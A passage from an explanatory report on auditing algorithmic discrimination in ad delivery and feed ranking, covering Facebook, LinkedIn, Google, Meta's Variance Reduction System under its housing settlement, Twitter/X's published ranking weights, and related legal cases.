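However, we can't divide the blame by assigning the skew under reach to Facebook and the rest to the advertiser. The reach and conversion ads ran at different times, so comparing the two goals does not control for who was online, as comparing the ads within each pair does. Imana and colleagues also report no test of whether the reduction could be due to chance, although it appeared in all three kinds of job. They argue that Facebook is responsible for any skew under reach, since an advertiser who picks that setting has not asked for people likely to respond.

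### What remains after ruling out qualifications

The driver ads show that Facebook was not just matching people to jobs by their qualifications. The two ads in a pair differed in the company's name, the picture, some of the wording and the linked page, so at least one of these differences must have caused the skew.

Imana and colleagues attribute the skew to "factors unrelated to qualification of users, such as revenue or engagement goals", and elsewhere add that Facebook may have trained its algorithms on biased data. The Instacart result fits each of these explanations. As in the 2019 experiments, the model could be predicting clicks or reproducing earlier advertisers' targeting. Facebook could also be protecting later revenue, if women who see too many irrelevant ads for pizza delivery jobs use the app less.

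The companies also differ in their customers. If more women than men order groceries through Instacart, Facebook's algorithms could have learned to associate the brand with women without any data on its drivers. Nvidia is well known for graphics cards used in video games, so the same problem may affect the software pair. MIT Technology Review suggested that the algorithms were somehow detecting who already does these jobs, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a company's workforce from that of its customers. An auditor could separate them by testing job ads for a company whose customers are mostly women and whose drivers are mostly men.

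### For-profit and public colleges

The same researchers later applied the method to race and education. In the US, Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% of those at public colleges. Studies have found that students at for-profit colleges earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired each of three for-profit colleges with a public one. All six offered part-time online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants, which reduced differences in who could enrol.

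| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

The researchers aimed each pair of ads at 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. They inferred each viewer's race from the viewer's region, as Ali and colleagues had done, and ran each pair again with the regions reversed. The first ads showed only a campus or a logo, and their headlines differed only in the college's name.

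In all six comparisons, the ad for the for-profit college reached a larger share of Black users. The difference was significant in every comparison except one of the two runs with American InterContinental. In one run, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State was 7 percentage points.

The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own ads. The for-profit colleges' ads showed Black faces more often than white ones, and the public colleges' ads showed white faces more often, so they picked one typical picture for each. The skew was now significant for all three pairs, and the gap between Strayer and Colorado State was 11 points in one run. The two versions used different audiences, so the faces may not explain the whole increase in skew, but Kaplan and colleagues had found that faces affect delivery by race.

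In a third set of tests, the researchers advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, each paired with a public university. The ad for DeVry University reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State. The ads for Grand Canyon and Keiser also reached audiences with a larger share of Black users than the ads for their public counterparts. Two of the three differences were statistically significant.

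Additional runs show why an auditor should not rely on the audience of a single ad. When the researchers used Florida and North Carolina to tell Black and white viewers apart, the audience for one for-profit college's ad was 52% Black. When they swapped the states, it was 70% Black. Something about the states evidently affected delivery, but it also affected the public college's ad, so the comparison between the two ads was still valid.

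These results match what the Equal Rights Center alleges in its lawsuit against Meta. Imana and colleagues tested for disparate impact, which does not require explaining the cause. They hypothesize that Meta's models learned from past data, since for-profit colleges have a history of targeting racial minorities. A model that predicts clicks and a model that copies old targeting could both have produced these results. The audit used only the "Traffic" objective, so it cannot show whether delivery differs under other objectives. People's familiarity with a college's brand could also contribute.

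The researchers suggest that the second pair showed less skew because its colleges differ less in racial make-up. Three pairs are too few to test this. With dozens of colleges, an auditor could check whether the skew follows current enrolment, past advertising or how often each group clicks.

### Hidden counties and guessed races

All these audits depend on knowing who saw the ads. LinkedIn does not report a viewer's county when two or fewer people there saw the ad. As a result, the 2021 audit could not assign a gender to 31% to 44% of impressions in the six ads for which it gives a breakdown. Imana and colleagues argue that the missing data does not distort their conclusions much, provided that every county has a similar mix of men and women.

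Losing so many impressions still weakens the test. If the hidden viewers of the Domino's and Instacart ads had the same gender mix as the visible ones, counting them would have raised Z from 1.6 to 2.1, which is significant. Hiding small counts can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose LinkedIn shows an ad to three people in each of ten men's counties and two in each of ten women's counties. The audience is 40% women, but the report includes only the men.

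Race is harder to measure because only a few states publish it in their voter records. Elsewhere, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates people's race from their surnames and where they live. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested it on North Carolina voters, whose race they could check. When they accepted any label with a probability above 50%, 47% of the people labelled Black were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

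Suppose an auditor picks 10,000 people labelled Black and 10,000 labelled white, but some of the labels are wrong. A neutral ad reaches 10% of everyone. A skewed job ad reaches 9% of people who are actually Black and 11% of everyone else.

| | Viewers labelled Black | Viewers labelled white | Apparent Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ad | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Skewed ad, if all labels were correct | 900 | 1,100 | 45% |
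| Skewed ad, with BISG's errors | 5,000 × 9% + 5,000 × 11% = 1,000 | 1,400 × 9% + 8,600 × 11% = 1,072 | 48.3% |

The gap between the ads shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.7, and Z falls from 3.2 to 1.1. An auditor would find no significant skew, although Black people were a fifth less likely than others to see the job ad.

Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, labelling errors always shrink a real skew and never create a false one. They assume, among other things, that delivery depends on a person's true race and is unrelated to the labelling errors. This assumption could easily fail. If a platform favours certain neighbourhoods and BISG uses the same neighbourhoods to guess race, the labels may fit the platform's behaviour better than true race does, and the measured gap would then be too large.

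They also show how to undo the shrinkage. Let x be the share of Black people who see the skewed ad and y the share of everyone else. The auditor knows BISG's error rates and can therefore write

5,000x + 5,000y = 1,000

1,400x + 8,600y = 1,072

Solving gives x = 9% and y = 11%, the true rates. But the correction magnifies random variation along with the gap. With no skew, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 13% of the time. Yet the researchers' corrected test would give a Z of about 2.9, which normally means that chance would produce such a result only roughly 1 time in 500. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not account for variance in the errors, so their claim that it detects skew more sensitively is probably too strong.

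A larger audience is a safer remedy. Stricter labels also help. When the researchers raised the required probability from 50% to 70%, the share of white people among those labelled Black fell from 47% to 38%. But the auditor must then leave out more people whose names are weak evidence of their race.

### People whom Google leaves unlabelled

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, examined a state agency's Google Search ads for a website that helps people start and run small businesses. The agency ran two campaigns for 31 weeks, with identical settings except for the bidding goal. One maximised clicks on the ad, and the other maximised conversions, which here meant a further click on the website. Google gives advertisers a third gender label, "unknown", for people whose gender it has not inferred. Excluding those people, men made up 55.0% of impressions in the click campaign and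 48.6% in the conversion campaign.

This resembles the switch between conversion and reach on Facebook, but without paired ads to control for other influences. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, and women converted slightly more often in the second, so the totals are consistent with software that optimizes for the goal the advertiser sets. But the conversion campaign's weekly figures fluctuated, and Corpus and Koenecke do not claim to have isolated a cause.

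Both percentages also leave out the unknown group. Suppose a campaign makes 330 impressions on men, 270 on women and 400 on people without a gender label. Men account for 55% of the labelled impressions. But if men account for only 40% of the unlabelled ones, the totals are 490 for men and 510 for women, and the skew reverses. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities, including an unknown group that was half men and one that was 58% men, but these are assumptions. Unlabelled people may well differ from the rest, since they tend to have less online presence, which is more common among poorer people.

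The agency later ran separate campaigns for men and women, which Facebook had prevented Lambrecht and Tucker from doing. In the click-maximising version, the agency spent almost the same amount on each gender, but men received 52.2% of the impressions because showing the ad to women cost more. This supports the idea that women can be more expensive to reach, but it doesn't show that rival advertisers are the reason. Google charges by the click, so the cost of an impression also depends on how often people click.

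### LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn also sells a search tool that ranks candidates for recruiters. Behzad, Devic and colleagues write in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* that the tool first retrieves people who match the search, then scores them by predicting whether they are qualified and whether they would reply to a recruiter.

LinkedIn then adjusts the order. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a re-ranking method that keeps each gender's share of the top results close to its share of all retrieved candidates. If 40% of the retrieved candidates are women, the first ten should include four women and the first 25 should include ten. LinkedIn had not publicly said that it used such a method for ads, so the method may not have affected the results of the 2021 ad audit.

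Behzad and colleagues collected search results without LinkedIn's knowledge and inferred candidates' gender mostly from first names. Their labels matched hand labels for 95% of a sample of 5,700 profiles. In nearly every search for which they could see most of the candidates, women were under-represented among the first 25, though the gap mostly disappeared by the hundredth candidate. When the researchers repeated searches on later days, the rate at which women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 was about seven percentage points higher than the rate for men.

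LinkedIn's own measure divides each group's actual share by its target share and takes the logarithm of the lowest ratio, so zero is a perfect match. In LinkedIn's tests, re-ranking improved the average for the first 100 candidates from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 23% to about 1% below target. In 12 searches with almost complete lists, Behzad and colleagues found significantly larger shortfalls than −0.011 among the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 candidates. The comparison is imperfect because LinkedIn's figures are several years old and the researchers used a cheaper version of the product, which shows only people within three connections of the account holder.

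They think the pattern suggests that LinkedIn re-ranks by gender, because the gap closes further down the list. This is weak evidence, since the gap must close by the end of any list. Suppose a search returns 120 people, 40% of them women, but women make up only 20% of the first 25. If the other 95 people appear in random order, women will still make up about 39% of the first 100. Many of the real lists were also short, and six of the eight in the researchers' most complete set had fewer than 200 candidates.

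The results also don't show whether LinkedIn's model rates women lower on qualifications or on willingness to reply. If the re-ranking works as described, it compares women only with women and men only with men, so it would hide both kinds of difference. To find out, an auditor would need both predictions and the order of candidates before LinkedIn adjusted it.

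## Testing a known change to Meta's ad delivery

Auditors can rarely check their conclusions about what a platform optimises, because the company keeps this secret. Meta's housing ads are a partial exception. In January 2023, as part of a legal settlement, Meta added a correction to its ad auction and published many of the details. The correction adjusts bids so that the audience for a housing ad resembles the people eligible to see it. Outsiders could therefore buy ads to test how much of a known rule they could detect.

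### What Meta agreed to

In June 2022, the US government filed a complaint accusing Meta of housing discrimination, together with a negotiated settlement. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). If the government had found the new system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the case would have gone to litigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms*.

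Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, argues in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that VRS brings an ad's audience closer to the eligible audience while protecting users' privacy. Austin also argues that Meta could not wait for the industry to agree on a definition of fairness before acting. Meta extended VRS to US job and credit ads in 2023, which the settlement did not require.

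### How the system corrects an audience

VRS compares two percentages for each demographic group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of the people who could have seen the ad, meaning those who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. This ratio weights people by the number of ads they saw in that time, so someone who saw 500 counts five times as much as someone who saw 100. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the ad's impressions.

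Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see an ad for a flat. In the past month the men saw 300 ads each and the women 500 each. Women's eligible ratio is then 500,000 / 800,000 = 62.5%, although they are only half of the people. If 450 of the ad's first 1,000 impressions go to women, their delivery ratio is 45%. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

variance = ½ × (|62.5% − 45%| + |37.5% − 55%|) = 17.5%

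The formula halves the sum because every misplaced impression counts twice, as one too many for men and one too few for women. Matching the eligible ratio would require moving 175 of the 1,000 impressions from men to women. An outsider who assumed the right share was 50% would calculate a variance of only 5%.

For race, the formula adds up the gaps for Black users, Hispanic users, white users and everyone else. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, the error-prone method based on surnames and neighbourhoods. Meta adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy and measures the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users.

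VRS repeats the measurement while the ad runs and corrects the audience by changing bids. As Imana and colleagues explain, a machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. It receives the latest variance measurement and a list of numbers summarising the person, but not the person's race or gender. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. The numbers summarising the person must carry some information related to race and gender, because otherwise the module could not determine which way to adjust the bid.

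A bid multiplier could reverse the results of the garage's auctions for Tom and Anna. In Anna's auction, the mechanic ad was worth $0.015 and lost to the phone ad, which was worth $0.025. If the platform multiplied the garage's bid for her by 2.1, the mechanic ad would be worth $2.10 × 1% + $0.005 = $0.026 and would win. Multiplying the bid for Tom by 0.6 would cut the mechanic ad's value from $0.035 to $0.023, and he would see the phone ad instead. These multipliers are invented because Meta does not publish the real ones.

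### Coverage targets and the outside reviewer

Meta and the government agreed on coverage targets, which set the percentage of housing ads that must have a variance of at most 10% and the percentage that must have a variance of at most 5%, so the settlement does not require every ad to match its eligible audience. In a joint letter with Meta, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave the court a schedule of targets that rose during 2023 and then stayed level. The schedule covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority of housing ads on Meta's platforms.

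| Variance | Target for first period | Reported for first period | Target from December 2023 | Reported for May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, recalculated Meta's reported figures and got exactly the same results. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying data. Guidehouse did test the effect of some possible errors. For instance, Meta leaves out impressions on people whose race or gender it can't establish, so for a small share of ads the totals by race and by gender differed by more than 20%. Meta still met every target when Guidehouse counted all of those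 ads as failures.

Guidehouse bought no test ads and received no information about costs. Checking the coverage figures also wouldn't reveal which ads Meta had corrected. An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets without correcting its largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 US political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. The 81% target for race lets 19% of ads miss the threshold. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. The researchers present no evidence that Meta has used this loophole in the settlement.

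### The same ad with and without a housing label

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running two copies of the same ad and labelling one as a housing ad, which should turn the system on. They could not do this with real housing ads, because Meta requires the label on those and may reject ads without it. They therefore used six ads for other things: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

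They ran each pair on three audiences of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender, and measured both attributes. This gave 36 paired comparisons, 18 for each attribute. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the housing label and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it fell below 5%. The Black share of the hair ad's audience fell from 60–65% to 43–44%. Chance would typically move the share in an ad of this size by only one or two percentage points, so it can't explain the drop.

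The gender comparisons are less informative because there was little to correct. In 15 of the 18 pairs, the variance was already below 5% without the label.

The researchers changed a label and inferred from public statements that it activates VRS. The label might also change something else about delivery. But the effect probably doesn't come from special labels in general, because labelling the hair ad as a job or credit ad changed its audience much less.

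The two copies also ran on separate audiences. This kept them from bidding against each other but meant they could face different competition from other advertisers. Because each test was repeated on three random samples, a difference in competition is unlikely to have produced such a consistent result.

Regional differences are harder to rule out as a cause of the original skew, because the researchers inferred race from location and, to save money, did not repeat the tests with the regions reversed. VRS would probably reduce a regional skew too, since Black and white users in these audiences lived in different regions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that VRS changes who sees an ad, but weaker evidence that race explains all of the skew VRS removed.

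### A baseline that assumes the system works

To calculate a variance, the researchers needed the eligible ratio, which only Meta can measure. They estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads with VRS turned on. The averages were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women.

The reasoning is circular. If VRS works, its ads should be close to the eligible ratio on average, so their average is a reasonable estimate of that ratio. But the researchers then used that estimate to test whether VRS brings ads closer to the eligible ratio. Any set of ads is centred on its own average, whether or not that average matches the eligible ratio.

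If the true eligible ratio were 60% Black, the unlabelled hair ads, at 60–65%, would have been close to it, and the housing label would have moved them about 17 points away from it. The same delivery figures would then support the opposite conclusion.

The researchers could check this baseline in a partly independent way. They had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta could not match everyone to an account. Based on Meta's estimates of audience size, the matched users were 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% men and 55% women. These figures are very close to the estimated baseline and make a true share of 60% Black users implausible.

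But they count accounts, while the eligible ratio also depends on how many ads each person sees. If the Black users in these audiences saw 20% more ads each than the white users, the eligible ratio would be

(43 × 1.2) / (43 × 1.2 + 57) = 47.5%

Against this baseline, the labelled hair ads would still be within 5 points of the target, and the unlabelled ones would still be at least 12 points away. So the main finding for the hair ad does not depend on the exact baseline, although the number of ads on each side of a threshold might change. The delivery data are available through the USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*, so anyone can try other baselines.

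One part of the result requires no baseline. With two racial groups, the variance is the distance between an ad's Black share and the chosen baseline. The published counts therefore imply that every labelled ad had an audience between 32% and 52% Black and that every unlabelled ad had an audience outside that range.

### Fewer people for the same money

Turning on VRS reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget would by itself raise the average cost by about 11%. A likely reason is that VRS gives up some cheap auctions and bids more in expensive ones. In the garage example, VRS lost the auction for Tom, which it could have won with a $1.00 bid, and won the auction for Anna with a $2.10 bid.

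A system can also reduce a disparity by levelling down, which means cutting the better-served group's exposure without increasing the other group's. In four of the six comparisons for the hair ad, both groups saw less of the ad when VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot without a matching gain for the other. The sample is small, and few people would be harmed by missing this ad, but the same could happen with an ad for a flat. The settlement doesn't prevent this, because it limits the differences between groups but sets no minimum for the number of people an ad must reach.

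The settlement's variance measure is also based on impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that if the eligible audience were half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance.

Matching on race and gender separately also does not guarantee a match on both together. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that VRS does not protect against discrimination based on a combination of identities. An ad could have zero variance for both race and gender if half its impressions went to Black men and half to white women, even though no Black women saw it.

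Some of the extra cost seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In most comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group. But as the researchers acknowledge, equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so the two methods may not have produced equally balanced audiences. Most advertisers could not split a campaign this way, because they do not know the race of the people in their audience. Meta could split it for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

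### A weaker correction for jobs and credit

The researchers also labelled the hair ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. Meta had said that VRS covered both categories, but the audiences were still 55–60% Black, compared with 60–65% without a label and 43–44% with the housing label. The variance stayed above 10% for both labels on all three audiences.

Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta applies more lenient standards where it isn't legally bound. This is a reasonable reading, but several internal rules could produce the same result. Meta might allow a larger variance for these categories, use smaller bid adjustments, or correct only some ads and leave this one out. Testing many different job ads would help show whether Meta corrects all of them slightly or a few fully. Testing one hair ad on three audiences can't show this, but it is enough to show that VRS does not treat every covered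 ad as it treats housing ads.

### What an auditor could have inferred without the documents

Suppose an auditor did not know about the settlement and saw only that the housing label moves the hair ad's audience to 43% Black. At least three rules would explain that shift. The platform might impose a fixed quota of about 43%, it might stop using predictions of relevance for housing ads, or it might measure the skew and correct it.

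The auditor could test for the quota by uploading a list with a different racial mix. Under a fixed quota, the audience would stay at 43% Black, while under the other two rules it would change with the list. Timing would help distinguish the other two. If the platform ignored relevance, the audience should be close to neutral from the start, whereas a system that corrects a measured skew can act only after one has developed. Imana and colleagues found that VRS began to take effect after a few hours, which fits a correction better.

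So by changing labels and audiences, an outsider could discover that a correction exists and works unevenly across categories, which direction it pushes an audience, and roughly what it costs. They could learn much less from a single skewed audience.

But no such test would show how the correction enters the auction. Raising the garage's bid for Anna from $1.00 to $2.10 adds 1.1 cents to the ad's total value, and adding 1.1 cents to its quality score would have the same effect on who wins. Advertisers don't see the adjusted bid or the quality score, so outsiders know only from Meta's description of the system that it adjusts the bid. They also cannot recover the size of the multiplier, the exact eligible ratio or any internal targets for job and credit ads.

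The test was also easier than most searches for a hidden objective because the researchers knew what VRS was supposed to do and had a label that turned it on. An auditor looking for an undisclosed rule would usually have to guess both what to measure and what to change.

### After June 2026

The settlement and the court's power to enforce it were both due to expire on 27 June 2026. Meta and the government could have jointly asked for a change, but there is no known public notice of an extension or an early end. Oversight therefore probably ended on schedule, but this is unconfirmed, and the U.S. Department of Justice last updated its web page on the case in January 2025.

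Whether VRS still runs is also unconfirmed. In July 2026, Meta's website still carried Austin's announcement, which describes the system in the present tense, but the announcement was last updated in December 2023. The settlement does not require Meta to keep the system after the agreement expires.

An advertiser could look for evidence by repeating the hair-ad experiment. Running two copies of the ad on each of three audiences, at $20 per ad, would cost $120. If the housing label still lowered the Black share of the ad's audience from around 60% to around 43%, some correction would almost certainly still be operating. If the label made no difference, Meta might have switched VRS off or weakened it too much for such a small test to detect.

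## What source code, company documents and legal proceedings added

Outsiders knew what to look for in Meta's housing ads because a legal settlement had made the rule public. In March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, the company voluntarily disclosed more by publishing much of the code that ranks posts in its "For You" feed. Many people had assumed that the feed favoured posts likely to provoke a reaction, and they could now check this against the company's formula.

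### Twitter's ranking formula

For each post that might appear in a person's feed, a model predicts how likely that person is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results. The 2023 weights below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023). The 2026 weights come from a later release described in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

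| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a cat photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. For an angry political post, the chances are 2%, 0.5% and 2%. With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

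- Cat photo: 0.5 × 5% + 1 × 1% + 13.5 × 0.5% = 0.103
- Political post: 0.5 × 2% + 1 × 0.5% + 13.5 × 2% = 0.285

The political post ranks far higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. But if there were a 0.05% chance that the user would report the post, the formula would subtract 0.185 from its score and the cat photo would rank slightly higher.

Twitter said it was not releasing its training data or "model weights", according to Social Media Today. Model weights are the numbers the prediction model learned in training, not the fixed weights in the table. Outsiders therefore knew how Twitter combined its predictions but could not calculate the predictions themselves.

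Even the fixed weights are a little uncertain. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, counts a reply as equal to 27 retweets, twice the figure in the table. Twitter may have changed the weight, since Landian News reports that it revised the list. But a reply in the revised list is worth exactly 27 likes, so someone may have confused likes with retweets.

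The code confirmed that Twitter's feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and it ruled out at least one version of that objective that the feed's outputs had left open. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter apparently did not use predictions of how long a user would pause on a post. People often stop to look at things they would never like or share, so a feed that maximised viewing time could look quite different.

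### X's later releases

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish new code within a week and again every four weeks. X released the code on 20 January. Social Media Today was sceptical about the promised updates because Musk had made a similar promise in 2023 and X had not kept it.

The new system relies on a large model adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. Helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the developers' statement in the May release that they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". This makes the program shorter but not necessarily easier to audit. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, compares the system with earlier versions and considers it less transparent than it first appears.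 Anyone can read a line of code that an engineer wrote to boost one person's posts, but if a model learns the same preference from data, the preference is spread across a huge number of weights and can't be found by reading the program.

X also withheld the fixed scoring weights at first, according to Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again*. After X published them on 13 August 2026, people immediately divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note explaining the mistake. Antipov reports that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it, and that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

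If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.5 × 2% = 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts 234 × 0.001% = 0.0023. The like matters about four times as much, even though the report's weight is 468 times larger. Someone who has the weights therefore cannot tell from them alone which reactions matter most to the ranking. An auditor who had only the feed would know even less, because each post would get the same score if the model doubled every predicted report rate and X halved the report weight.

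JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions and several adjustments made after the weighted sum. For example, posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score, and an author's second and third posts count for less than the first. After ranking, X can move ordinary posts around so that ads appear next to suitable content. The model now also predicts viewing time. Each predicted second adds 0.004 to the score, so ten seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like.

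When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight for their original posts from 5 to 20. The change gives a friend's post almost no help if the viewer is unlikely to reply to it. This condition would be very hard to identify from outside. An auditor who compared feeds before and after the change would see more posts from friends and might conclude that X had started to favour friends in general. To discover the condition, the auditor would have to think of looking for friends' posts that people read without answering, and then find some.

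The code doesn't show why X chose these weights. Replies might score highly because users enjoy conversations or because conversations keep users on the site, where they see more ads. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says the company wants people to audit the code and end up with a system they trust, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. Without an independent check, outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it published. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

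### Two audits of the feed

Twitter's researchers had measured a group disparity in the feed well before the company published any code. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) used a long-running experiment in which nearly two million randomly chosen daily users kept a chronological feed. They compared how widely politicians' posts spread among these users and among users with the personalised, ranked feed. An amplification of 0% means that ranking did not change the posts' reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it.

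In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. They found no evidence that ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderates.

Because Twitter assigned users at random, the ranking must have caused the extra reach. But the researchers did not find out why it helped one side more, even with data that no outsider could get. The high weight on replies in the 2023 formula could explain the gap if posts by right-wing politicians attract more replies, even though the formula contains no term for politics. This is only a hypothesis, since Twitter may have used other weights in 2020 and the gap could have come from likes or retweets instead.

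The researchers measured only outputs in this study. They needed Twitter to assign the feeds, but they could have reached the same conclusions without seeing any of its code.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had no such help for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect posts from each person's ranked feed and the posts a chronological feed would have shown. They then asked the users about each post. Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

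The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see each post. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it selected. This is a stronger test of an objective than a group disparity, because two hypotheses about the objective predict different results. If Twitter had been optimising for what users say they want, and doing it well, users should have preferred its political posts to those in a chronological feed.

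So outputs and a survey were enough to count against one named objective, at least for political posts, but not to establish engagement as the real one. A feed that maximised anger could have produced the same result, as could one designed to satisfy users that predicted their wishes badly. Milli and colleagues described the ranking as engagement-based, and Twitter's code supported that description the following month.

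The researchers also re-ranked the collected posts by users' stated preferences. The new order contained less anger and hostility, but it might have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer posts from the other side. An auditor can learn these effects of a different objective without knowing the platform's current one.

### What the US government alleged about Meta

Legal investigators can ask a company for documents and question its staff, so they may be able to establish facts that no ad buyer could. In a June 2022 complaint against Meta, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the algorithms deciding which Facebook users receive housing ads rely in part on traits that the Fair Housing Act protects, including race, religion and sex. The U.S. housing department had investigated Meta before referring the case.

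The complaint was about what information goes into the predictions, which the Facebook audits had not shown. Ali and colleagues changed the ads and observed who received them, but they did not change anything about the users, so they could not tell whether Facebook's software looked up a person's gender. Software that has never received anyone's gender can still send bodybuilding ads to men by using the pages they follow.

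The government argued that relying on protected traits was disparate treatment and that the resulting differences between groups were disparate impact. Proving that Meta used a trait on purpose would not prove that Meta wanted to keep a group from seeing housing ads. It would not identify the model's objective either, since models with different training targets could use race or sex as an input.

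No court ruled on the allegation, because Meta settled. It agreed to correct the delivery of housing ads and to stop offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found users who resembled people the advertiser already knew.

### Global Witness's tests in the Netherlands

A Dutch case produced an admission on the question the American settlement had left open. Global Witness had repeated its British job-ad test in five more countries. According to the Curaçao Chronicle, in the Netherlands it ran nine gender-neutral ads for real vacancies and asked Facebook to show them to adults living there.

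| Job | Where | Largest group in the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Mechanic | Netherlands | 96% men |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Mechanic | All six countries | 90.9% men |
| Preschool teacher | All six countries | 78.6% women |

The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, published the figure for Dutch mechanics in *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. The news site Ekklesia reported the other figures. A shortage of women on Facebook can't explain both the first and second rows.

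Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which based its 2025 finding against Meta on them. The institute classed displaying job ads on Facebook as a service, which brought it under Dutch equal treatment law.

Meta had to explain its precautions, not its objective. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in...*, the institute expected evidence that Meta had measured how far the algorithm promoted stereotypes and had taken steps to neutralise them, but Meta did not provide it.

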